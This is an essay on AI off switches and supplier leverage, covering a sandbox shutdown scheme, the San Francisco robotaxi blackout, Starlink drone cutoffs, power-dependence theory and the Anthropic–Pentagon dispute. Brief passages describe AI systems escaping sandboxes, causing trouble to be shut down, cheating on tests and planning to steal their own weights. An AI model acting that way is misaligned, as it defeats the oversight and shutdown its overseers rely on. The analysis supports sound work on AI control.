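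Conitzer imagines two sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, one inside the other, with a simple and reliable off switch just outside the inner one. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but deliberately make the inner one weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the system escape it. The switch could be, for example, a public web page that shuts the system down when it visits. If the system gained unrestricted access to the internet, it would go to that page and stop. Unlike an ordinary switch, this one wouldn't depend on anybody noticing the danger.

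In the version with a promise, shutdown directs the system by serving as its reward for good work. Whoever can withhold that reward can direct the system. A power company that cut the supply early would give the system what it wanted before it had done the work. People also usually switch off machines that cause trouble, so a machine that wants to shut down might cause trouble on purpose.

Conitzer raises many objections himself. The system might stop itself destructively, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Training might give it a different goal from the intended one. It might find its way out only years later, after people have come to depend on it, and they would lose it suddenly. If the system keeps shutting down, developers might strengthen the inner sandbox until it no longer works as a warning.

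He sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, and acknowledges that it assumes a lot. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, and systems could escape the inner sandbox at 60 and became dangerous at 80. For the proof to hold, developers would have to test a system between 60 and 80 before building a stronger one. That system would have to escape and press the switch immediately, and the developers would then have to stop building stronger systems. If they jumped from 55 to 85, the scheme would give no warning.

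Conitzer presents the scheme as an addition to other safety methods, which seems the right way to judge it. It might catch a dangerous system that the other methods miss, but it would be unwise to rely on all its assumptions holding at once.

### Standing by without stepping in

A supplier could watch an AI system all day, ready to cut its power, and never do so because it approves of everything the system does. Such a supplier may seem to control the system's behaviour, since the system does only what the supplier allows.

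The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar situation in a 1969 paper on moral responsibility. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can make him do it, but would rather not interfere, so he waits to see what Jones decides. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing and contributes nothing to a result he had guaranteed. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the act even though he couldn't have avoided it.

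The supplier has less power than Black, who could have made Jones do the particular thing Black wanted. If an AI system is about to write a bad report, the supplier can prevent that report but can't make the system write a good one. So if Jones's act isn't Black's doing when Black merely stands by, it is even harder to see how the system's act could be the supplier's doing when the supplier stands by.

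Some philosophers, including David Widerker, question whether Frankfurt's example is coherent. Black needs a sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign is completely reliable, Jones's decision may already be settled, and if it isn't, Black may step in too late. Suppliers face the second problem in practice, because they need a warning before the harm occurs.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed Frankfurt's idea in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They distinguish guidance control from regulative control, which is the power to make things go either way. For example, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor does nothing, but would have steered right if she had tried to go left. The learner has guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she couldn't have made it go anywhere else. On their account, an agent has guidance control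 only if the act comes from a process that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons, so the agent would sometimes act differently given good reason to.

The driving instructor has a steering wheel, but a power company's position is more like being able to cut the engine. The company can't choose where the car goes, so it has neither guidance control nor full regulative control.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted guidance control to machines in a 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and proposed two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for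 its effects.

One way to apply the tracking condition is to ask what would happen if someone's reasons changed. If a power company's managers decided that an agent should work on vaccines instead of advertising, the agent would carry on with the advertising, whereas an operator who decided the same could rewrite the agent's instructions. Neither condition requires the ability to interrupt a system, so a person without that ability could still have meaningful control through the system's design.

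A company can also have a working switch without having meaningful control. OpenAI had such a switch in July, but its agents were trying to cheat on their test, which OpenAI did not want. The attack is easy to trace back to the staff who designed and launched the test, but it is much less clear that any of them understood what the agents could do together.

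## What changes when the system is a vehicle or a drone?

Unlike a data centre, a car or a drone may be moving when a supply fails, so it matters where it stops as well as whether it stops. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left driverless taxis standing at junctions across the city, although they carried their own batteries. The taxis belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google.

### What a driverless car takes from its surroundings

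A driverless car carries the computers that steer and brake it. It still relies on several outside suppliers, but most of them can fail without immediately stopping the car.

| Input | What the car uses it for | What the car can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Road access | Somewhere it can physically and legally drive | Stay parked, or leave by a road that is still open |
| Traffic signals | Working out whose turn it is | Treat the junction as a four-way stop |
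| Mobile network | Receiving trips, orders and advice | Drive on until it needs an answer from someone |
| Remote staff | Advice in confusing situations | Drive where its software is confident, and wait where it isn't |
| Charging | Refilling the battery | Drive on the charge it has left |

The battery lets the car run for hours without drawing power from the grid. If a car has 80 kilowatt-hours left and uses 8 kilowatts on average for driving, heating and its computers, it can run for ten hours.

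Remote staff usually don't drive the car. *Express Terms* (2026), draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes it in real time. An assistant might tell a car it is safe to cross a junction, and the car then works out how to cross.

### The San Francisco power cut

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. on Saturday 20 December, after a fire in a substation. PG&E (2025), the utility that owns the substation, says the outage peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 households and businesses without power. PG&E restored power to most of them within six to eight hours and to the last at 4:31 a.m. on Tuesday.

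Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits until somebody answers.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and the staff fell behind. Some cars stayed at dark junctions, adding to the congestion, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service.

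A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, each of which may be blocking a lane, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were there. The authority probably counted stops as cars.

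At least three of the stalled cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the authority's account of a city hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

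It is less clear how much the mobile network contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the outage also knocked out cellular networks, while Waymo blames the number of requests. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure".

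### What the power company changed and what it didn't choose

The outage caused by PG&E's fire changed how hundreds of cars behaved. Some waited at junctions they would otherwise have crossed, and others returned to their depots early. But nobody at PG&E chose which cars would wait, where, or for how long. If the company's managers had wanted the cars to keep clear of the fire station, the outage would still have affected the cars in the same way.

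Waymo's software determined how the cars responded to a dark signal, and Waymo has since changed it. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for help. One of its product directors said at the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo has also added an alarm that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. If the same substation burned again, the cars should respond differently because of changes that Waymo made and PG&E had no part in.

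Someone who knew the software well could have directed the cars a little by cutting power to the signals at one junction and leaving the next one lit, which might have delayed cars on a chosen street. A city traffic department uses a similar, modest power every day when it changes lights from green to red. A substation fire is a much cruder way to direct traffic, and Waymo's update should make dark signals less useful for directing its cars.

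The outage also cut power at some of Waymo's own sites, so the company began calling cars back at about 3 p.m. Waymo itself decided how to respond to PG&E's failure.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, got a more specific result without interfering with any supply. He asked Waymo to take its cars off the road, and the company complied, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Lurie was able to explain what he wanted to people who could direct the cars, which he couldn't have done by cutting the power.

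### Stopping a moving machine safely

Koopman, quoted in Fortune, explains that driverless cars generally stop and request help when they may not be able to handle a situation. This is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopping in the same hour can block streets that ambulances need.

A system that moves therefore needs a safe state, a condition in which it causes no new danger once it has stopped. The closest term in California's draft rules is "minimal risk condition", defined as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car stopped in the middle of a junction could arguably meet that definition because it is unlikely to hit anything, but it isn't in a safe state if it is blocking a fire engine.

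Whether a place is safe also depends on the other cars. According to a post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, and software that treats each car separately may not find the right order.

Moving to a safer place can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over after a collision is normally a good rule, but the car had failed to detect where she was.

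Cutting the power is more dangerous when the machine is in the air. A four-rotor drone can't glide. If its motors stop at 100 metres, it hits the ground about four and a half seconds later at roughly 160 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. So instead of stopping the motors when a drone loses its radio link, manufacturers commonly program it to hover, land or fly back to where it took off. All of these need a working battery, and flying back also needs some way to navigate.

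Stopping a vehicle or drone safely therefore means keeping it running a little longer, and someone must decide in advance what it will do in that time. A supplier that cuts off a moving machine relies on the operator to have made that decision well. After the blackout, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power and the mobile network together and block some of the roads, so many cars might need help when nobody could reach them.

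### Authority over the road

The state of California supplies neither the electricity nor the mobile network that robotaxis use, but it decides whether they may use public roads.

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate a driverless service and to test driverless cars. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the suspension took effect immediately and had no set end. The department gave several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, linked the decision to the collision on 2 October and to Cruise's failure to disclose all the details.

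Cruise's cars still had charged batteries, a network and usable roads after the order, and they stayed off the streets because the company obeyed it. Such an order can also be more selective than cutting the power. The DMV left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so the same cars could still use the same roads with a person at the wheel. It also told the company what it had to do to get the suspended permits back.

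California has since given local emergency officials a faster and narrower power. Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777) was a response to driverless cars in San Francisco that had impeded firefighters and driven into crime scenes, according to the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Ting (2024). Its main provisions, in section 38751 of the California Vehicle Code (2024), took effect on 1 July 2026, about six months after the blackout.

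Under the statute, an emergency official can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that specifies an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The message must include the restriction's initial duration, which officials can extend.

The company has two minutes to send the instruction, but the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave. An earlier draft of the California DMV's rules would have prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area at all, but the department changed that definition to match the statute after critics objected that the draft went beyond it. Even so, the department's announcement of the final rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says that cars already inside must exit, no others may enter, and violations may put a company's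 permit at risk. A company could therefore send the instruction on time and still have a car stuck in traffic inside the area.

The statute also addresses unanswered hotlines. A remote human operator must answer an official's call within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The last option gives the official some power to direct a particular car. A firefighter can have it moved across the street, whereas a single on/off choice conveys only one bit. But this works only if the company answers and the car can still receive the command. A legal right to give orders would have been of little use to the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes on the night of the blackout.

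The new rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 also let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company applying to run a driverless service to specify the conditions its cars are designed for, including the area, and to certify that they can't drive themselves anywhere else. The boundary is then part of the software, so the police don't have to guard it.

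The state decides where the cars may go but has little say over what they do within those limits, where the company still chooses the routes and its passengers choose the destinations. The state's control over these choices grows as the permitted area gets smaller. If officials close every street but one, they have effectively chosen the car's route.

### Starlink and the drones in Ukraine

A network provider can set boundaries too. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, has connected Ukrainian forces since the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. They use it for ordinary communications and for some drones. Many of these drones have a human pilot who receives video and sends commands over the link, so the conflict offers better evidence about remotely operated machines than about AI.

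In the best-known incident, Ukraine sent sea drones, which are uncrewed boats full of explosives, towards the Russian fleet in Crimea in September 2022. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction.

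In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate episode, citing sources who said that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage in late September 2022 in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were counterattacking. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim had trouble hitting their targets. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify an error. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that SpaceX had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

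By early 2026 Russian forces were also using Starlink terminals obtained unofficially, and had mounted some on attack drones. The satellite link let a pilot steer a drone far beyond the range of an ordinary radio. In February, Ukraine and SpaceX restricted the service in Ukraine to terminals on an approved list. Ukrainian officials also described a speed limit, reportedly about 75 kilometres an hour, above which a terminal would lose its connection. Fixed-wing drones usually fly faster than that, so the limit would disconnect them without affecting soldiers using terminals in trenches.

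Ukrainian officials said the restriction badly disrupted Russian communications and assaults, though they had an interest in saying so. The effect on drones is hard to separate from the effect on the troops' other communications. Some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered their terminals also lost service.

In these episodes, SpaceX decided where the service worked, and later which terminals could use it and how fast they could move. It did not choose targets or fly drones. A pilot with a working terminal could still attack a bridge, follow a truck or turn back, and SpaceX's settings did not distinguish between these actions.

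Unlike PG&E's fire, Musk's refusal over Crimea was a veto of a particular operation. By his own account, he knew what the Ukrainians wanted the coverage for and refused because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Choosing which operation to prevent is more than an indiscriminate power to stop, but he could not have made Ukraine send the boats somewhere else. In the Kherson case, if Reuters' sources are right, he also affected the course of a battle, though the commanders on both sides still decided how to respond.

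A network provider has less influence over drones that can do more without a connection. Some drones in Ukraine can lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres without a link. If the provider cuts the network at that point, the drone keeps going and the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

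## When does dependence give a supplier leverage, and what if it runs both ways?

SpaceX had leverage over Ukraine in 2022 because Ukrainian forces needed satellite internet and had no comparable network to switch to. The American sociologist Richard Emerson based a general theory of power on this kind of dependence. His theory helps explain which suppliers can make demands of an AI company, and what happens when other people depend on the company's AI.

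### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treats power as a property of a relation between two parties. To say that a power company "has power" means little until one adds over whom. He defines B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and proposes that it equals A's dependence on B:

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

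A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something that B can help it get, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. Emerson left the exact formula to experiments, but he insisted on counting what A would have to give up to use each alternative.

Suppose an AI company makes $100 million a year from one data centre. If only one power company can supply the site, the AI company should be willing to give up almost $100 million a year to keep its connection. If it could run the site on gas turbines for an extra $30 million a year, it should refuse any demand that would cost more than that. The option of buying turbines reduces the power company's leverage by 70%, even if the AI company never buys them.

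The power company also depends on the AI company. A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so at $70 each the power company would lose about $61 million in annual sales by cutting it off. Its net loss would be smaller, because it would save the cost of generating the electricity or could sell it to someone else. If other data centres are waiting for a connection, it may lose almost nothing. A rural power company with no other large customer would lose far more.

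Emerson calls the difference between two sides' power a "power advantage". If they depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each may still have a lot of influence over the other.

He argues that unequal relations are unstable, because the stronger side is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for ways to reduce it. An AI company that depended too heavily on a power company could restore the balance in four ways:

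- Need the supply less, for example by moving its most urgent work to another site.
- Find an alternative, such as gas turbines.
- Make the power company want its business more, perhaps by offering to pay for new lines.
- Leave the power company with fewer alternatives, by agreeing with other data centre owners that they will all refuse the same terms.

A power company that threatens a cut may therefore get its way once and find turbines outside the building a year later.

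The weaker side can also get used to a demand until meeting it no longer hurts, which Emerson calls cost reduction. An AI company might learn to pause its training runs whenever the grid is short of electricity. It would then mind such requests less but depend on the power company just as much as before.

### A supplier that never cuts

Many suppliers never threaten anyone, but they still have power under Emerson's definition, which treats power as a potential that exists whether or not anyone uses it.

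The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a different test in his 1957 paper *The Concept of Power*, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and silently commanding drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A police officer who sends them down a different street does have power over them.

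Dahl measured power as a difference between two probabilities. Suppose an AI company would allow a safety audit with probability 0.9 if its power company demanded one, and 0.3 if it didn't. The power company's power over that decision is then 0.6. If the AI company would ignore the demand, the power company has no power over the decision, even though it controls the electricity. Dahl called a resource such as the electricity supply the base of someone's power, and considered it inert until somebody exploits it. By his measure, a supplier that never cuts service may still have power, but only if a demand from it would change what the AI company does.

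In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may live as he likes for years, but only because the master lets him. By this definition, a cloud company that could close an AI company's account at any time and for any reason would dominate that company from the day the account opened. A power company would not dominate its customers if it could disconnect them only on fixed grounds and had to answer for its mistakes.

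The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that an unused power reduces someone's freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. A one-in-a-million chance of a cut would then barely reduce the AI company's freedom. But even if Pettit is right, domination doesn't amount to the power to direct. The kind master doesn't choose how the slave spends the afternoon, and the cloud company doesn't choose what the AI company's agents do.

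### Leverage over the operator

Emerson, Dahl and Pettit all describe power over people or groups, who can weigh a demand and give in to it. An AI company can do this but most AI systems can't, so a supplier usually has leverage over the operator rather than the system.

If a power company wanted an AI agent to stop contacting hospitals, it could threaten to disconnect the operator, which could then block the hospitals' addresses in minutes. The power company would be directing the agent through the operator, so it could control the agent only as well as the operator could, and it would have trouble checking whether the operator had complied.

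A 2026 proposal would have governments use this leverage by attaching conditions to the grid connections of very large AI data centres. An applicant would disclose who owned the site, who its main customers were, whether they would train or run the most advanced models there, and how to shut the site down in an emergency. Independent auditors would check these answers and test the shutdown procedures, and a safety or security agency would judge the risks. An applicant that didn't comply might get less electricity, wait longer for a connection or be refused one.

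Quebec's public power company, Hydro-Québec, can already require cryptocurrency miners on a special tariff to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. On those terms, a 100 MW AI site would have to drop to about 5 MW for up to 3.4% of the year. Hydro-Québec can also charge a customer differently if it requested a connection for another purpose and is found mining cryptocurrency within five years. In Singapore, companies apply to the government for a share of new data centre capacity, and projects that use new forms of green energy may get more. These rules show that a grid connection can depend on what the customer does with the electricity, though they have nothing to do with AI safety.

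The proposal acknowledges serious limits. Electricity supply is less concentrated than AI chip supply. A company could generate its own power, build in another country, divide its work among smaller sites or pass off AI work as ordinary cloud computing. Energy regulators may have no legal authority over what the computers do, and lobbying could weaken the rules until they made little difference. Governments might also misuse the disclosures for surveillance or censorship. The proposal therefore recommends studying such conditions as one layer of defence among several.

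Most of these ways around the rules are alternatives in Emerson's sense, so the conditions would constrain a company with no other source of power much more than one with its own gas turbines. The author suggests that governments might apply similar conditions to private generators. The leverage would then come from the government's legal authority, since a company that generates its own power wouldn't need anyone else's electricity.

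### When other people need the system

Emerson's equation works in the other direction too. As hospitals and banks come to rely on an AI system, its operator gains power over them, and a government finds it harder to have the system switched off. A simple rule shows how much harder. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm that cutting it off would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the cut. Cutting is worthwhile on average when:

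p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

Under the rule for pausing a test after a security alert, the loss from pausing counted only if the system turned out to be harmless. Here patients lose a service even if the system behind it was dangerous, so the loss always counts.

If the cut costs $2 billion and would avoid $100 billion of harm, it is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 2%. The threshold rises as more of society relies on the system. The costs in this table are invented:

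| Who relies on the system | Cost of cutting it off | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary users | $2 billion | 2% |
| Banks as well | $10 billion | 10% |
| Banks and hospitals | $30 billion | 30% |
| Banks, hospitals and the power grid | $80 billion | 80% |

In the bottom row, the power company needs the AI system to run the grid, so cutting off the system's power could disrupt the company's own service. If the cutoff cost more than $100 billion, it would do more harm than good even if everyone knew the system was dangerous.

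The threshold also rises if the cut would prevent only some of the damage. If copies in other buildings would still do half of it, the cut avoids $50 billion of harm, and its $2 billion cost is justified only if the probability of harm is at least 4%.

Dependence can reach this level without anyone choosing it. If the cost of cutting off the system starts at $2 billion and grows by 30% a year, it reaches about $28 billion after ten years. The government would then need to be 28% sure of the danger before acting, even though the system would be no safer.

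People may not follow the rule. A reader who replied to Sourbut's list of what makes a system hard to unplug predicted that pulling the plug would become unthinkable, even if everyone agreed there was a 1% chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, a 1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 trillion, or roughly eight months of the world's economic output, so the rule would justify a very expensive cut. If the prediction is right, people would still refuse because the costs of the cut are immediate and certain, while extinction is a later and uncertain danger.

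### Making a cut cheaper

Cutting power to a shared data centre can also harm people who don't use the AI system. The proposal on grid connections would have data centre owners say in advance which of their computing can wait. A training run can usually wait a day, but a system that handles emergency calls can't. If the owner also put the two on separate circuits, an official could cut power to the training run and leave the emergency system on.

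Hospitals and banks can also reduce the losses from a cut by keeping another way to work. For example, hospital staff can regularly practise using paper records. If hospitals prepared so well that they lost almost nothing, the threshold in the table's third row would fall from 30% to about 10%. This is Emerson's remedy of finding alternatives, with society as the weaker side.

Lost revenue is harder to deal with, because the company that can shut the system down is also the one that loses the money. Suppose a company would lose $3 billion by shutting its system down, and would bear only $10 billion of the $100 billion in harm the system would cause if it were dangerous. Looking only at its own interests, the company would wait until the probability of danger exceeded 30%. For society as a whole, the shutdown would be worthwhile above 3%, if the $3 billion were the whole cost.

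Revenue may also affect how a company estimates the danger. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, when companies saw AI models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, saying for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Those reasons may sometimes have been right, because an artificial test can provoke behaviour that wouldn't occur in ordinary use. But a company that earns billions from a system has a strong interest in a low estimate of *p*, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to estimate it too.

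### Losing influence without an emergency

The cost rule is useful in an emergency, when officials can identify a danger and compare it with the harm a cut would cause. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without such an emergency.

They argue that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did most of this work, institutions would need people less, so by Emerson's equation people would have less power over them. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Each employer might replace staff for sensible reasons, and competitors would put pressure on any that held back. Companies that grew rich from AI could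 then lobby for laws encouraging further replacement.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil needs little tax revenue from its citizens, and may feel less need to listen to them.

Critics reply that people could use AI systems to notice the problem and defend their interests, if those systems reliably did what their users wanted. People would also still have votes and own property. But those rights depend on courts and governments continuing to respect them, and the argument is that these institutions would have less reason to do so. The comparison with oil is also open to question. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and did not find that reliance on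 oil and minerals made them more authoritarian.

The argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how people could lose bargaining power than as a forecast that they will lose all of it. An off switch would do little to prevent that loss, because no single system would be responsible for it. By the time people wanted to reverse the process, cutting off AI systems' supplies might mean losing most of the economy.

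### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department decided that depending on Anthropic was too risky. The two sides then argued in court about how much power Anthropic had over models the military was already using.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That autumn it told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

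The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

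Hegseth's two threats imply different views of who depended on whom. A department with plenty of other vendors would have little reason to force Anthropic to work for it. Judge Rita Lin noted in the order that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth issued the formal designation in early March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic said it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. Each side evidently needed the other, but the department could also threaten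 Anthropic's business with other companies, and Anthropic had no similar threat.

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the department had relied on two different statutes. The department's written justification had depended largely on the claim that Anthropic would have a back door into its models after the military deployed them. Anthropic told the California court that it could not see how the department used Claude and could not technically enforce its restrictions, which were only contract terms. Claude Gov did include software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

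By the time Lin ruled on 27 August, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic lacked such access. Anthropic had far more power over its own commercial service, where it withdrew two models in June. The government now argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's public criticism. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for that criticism.

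The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the decision, explains that the government had abandoned the claim about deployed models in this case too. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them.

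ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the court's majority as saying the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic's position was almost the reverse of a power company's. It could not switch off a copy of Claude Gov that the military was already running, but it had influenced that copy's behavior through training and could influence the next version too. The department could keep using the installed copy without Anthropic's help, but would still depend on Anthropic for improvements.

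Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable concern for a department that can't easily replace a supplier. But Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly, so the department could have chosen another vendor before relying on Claude for those uses. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

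The majority's reasoning could also apply to other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by saying it would cut off a government customer that didn't pay its bills.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court intervenes, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their defence work.

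## Who may lawfully cut an AI system off?

A power company can physically disconnect a data centre at any time, but it may lawfully do so only on certain grounds. The usual grounds, such as unpaid bills and unsafe wiring, don't depend on what the computers are doing.

### A utility's ordinary grounds

Texas has fairly typical rules. An electric utility can disconnect a customer who hasn't paid a bill or a required deposit, or whose equipment interferes with other people's supply, but it must normally give written notice first. It can disconnect without notice if it finds a dangerous condition, or if someone has tampered with the meter or connected the building without permission. In most of the state, where customers buy electricity from competing retailers, the retailer decides to disconnect a customer for not paying, and a separate company that owns the wires disconnects them.

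Suppose an electricity distribution company learned that AI agents in a data centre were breaking into a hospital's computers. The company could call the operator or the police. It might argue that the attack was a dangerous condition, but that ground for disconnection seems meant for hazards such as damaged wiring. If the company cut the power anyway and turned out to be wrong, other businesses in the building could demand compensation.

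A utility can gain further grounds for disconnecting a large customer by writing them into the customer's contract, and the proposal to attach safety conditions to grid connections would work similarly. Cloud companies already have broader grounds. Their standard terms commonly let them suspend an account that breaks the law or threatens other people's security, so a cloud company that discovered the same attack could probably stop it lawfully within minutes.

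The law is less settled when a website wants to shut out an agent. Perez expects such disputes to start from older cases about programs that collect data automatically. In 2000 a court barred such a program from eBay after it had got past the company's technical blocks. LinkedIn blocked a data-collecting firm called hiQ, but hiQ persuaded a court to suspend the block. LinkedIn prevailed only after more than five years, on the basis of its user agreement.

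### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, gives utilities a severe electricity shortage as another reason to cut off large data centres. Texas had such a shortage in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled power stations and utilities cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand to save the grid from collapse. These deliberate cuts, which engineers call firm load shed, lasted nearly three days.

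The law's disconnection rule covers sites with a demand of at least 75 MW that connect to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025. It exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. Before a covered site connects, the local utility must have a procedure for reducing the site's demand during firm load shed and make sure any necessary equipment is in place. The rule would apply to a new 100 MW data centre, but probably not to two separate 40 MW ones.

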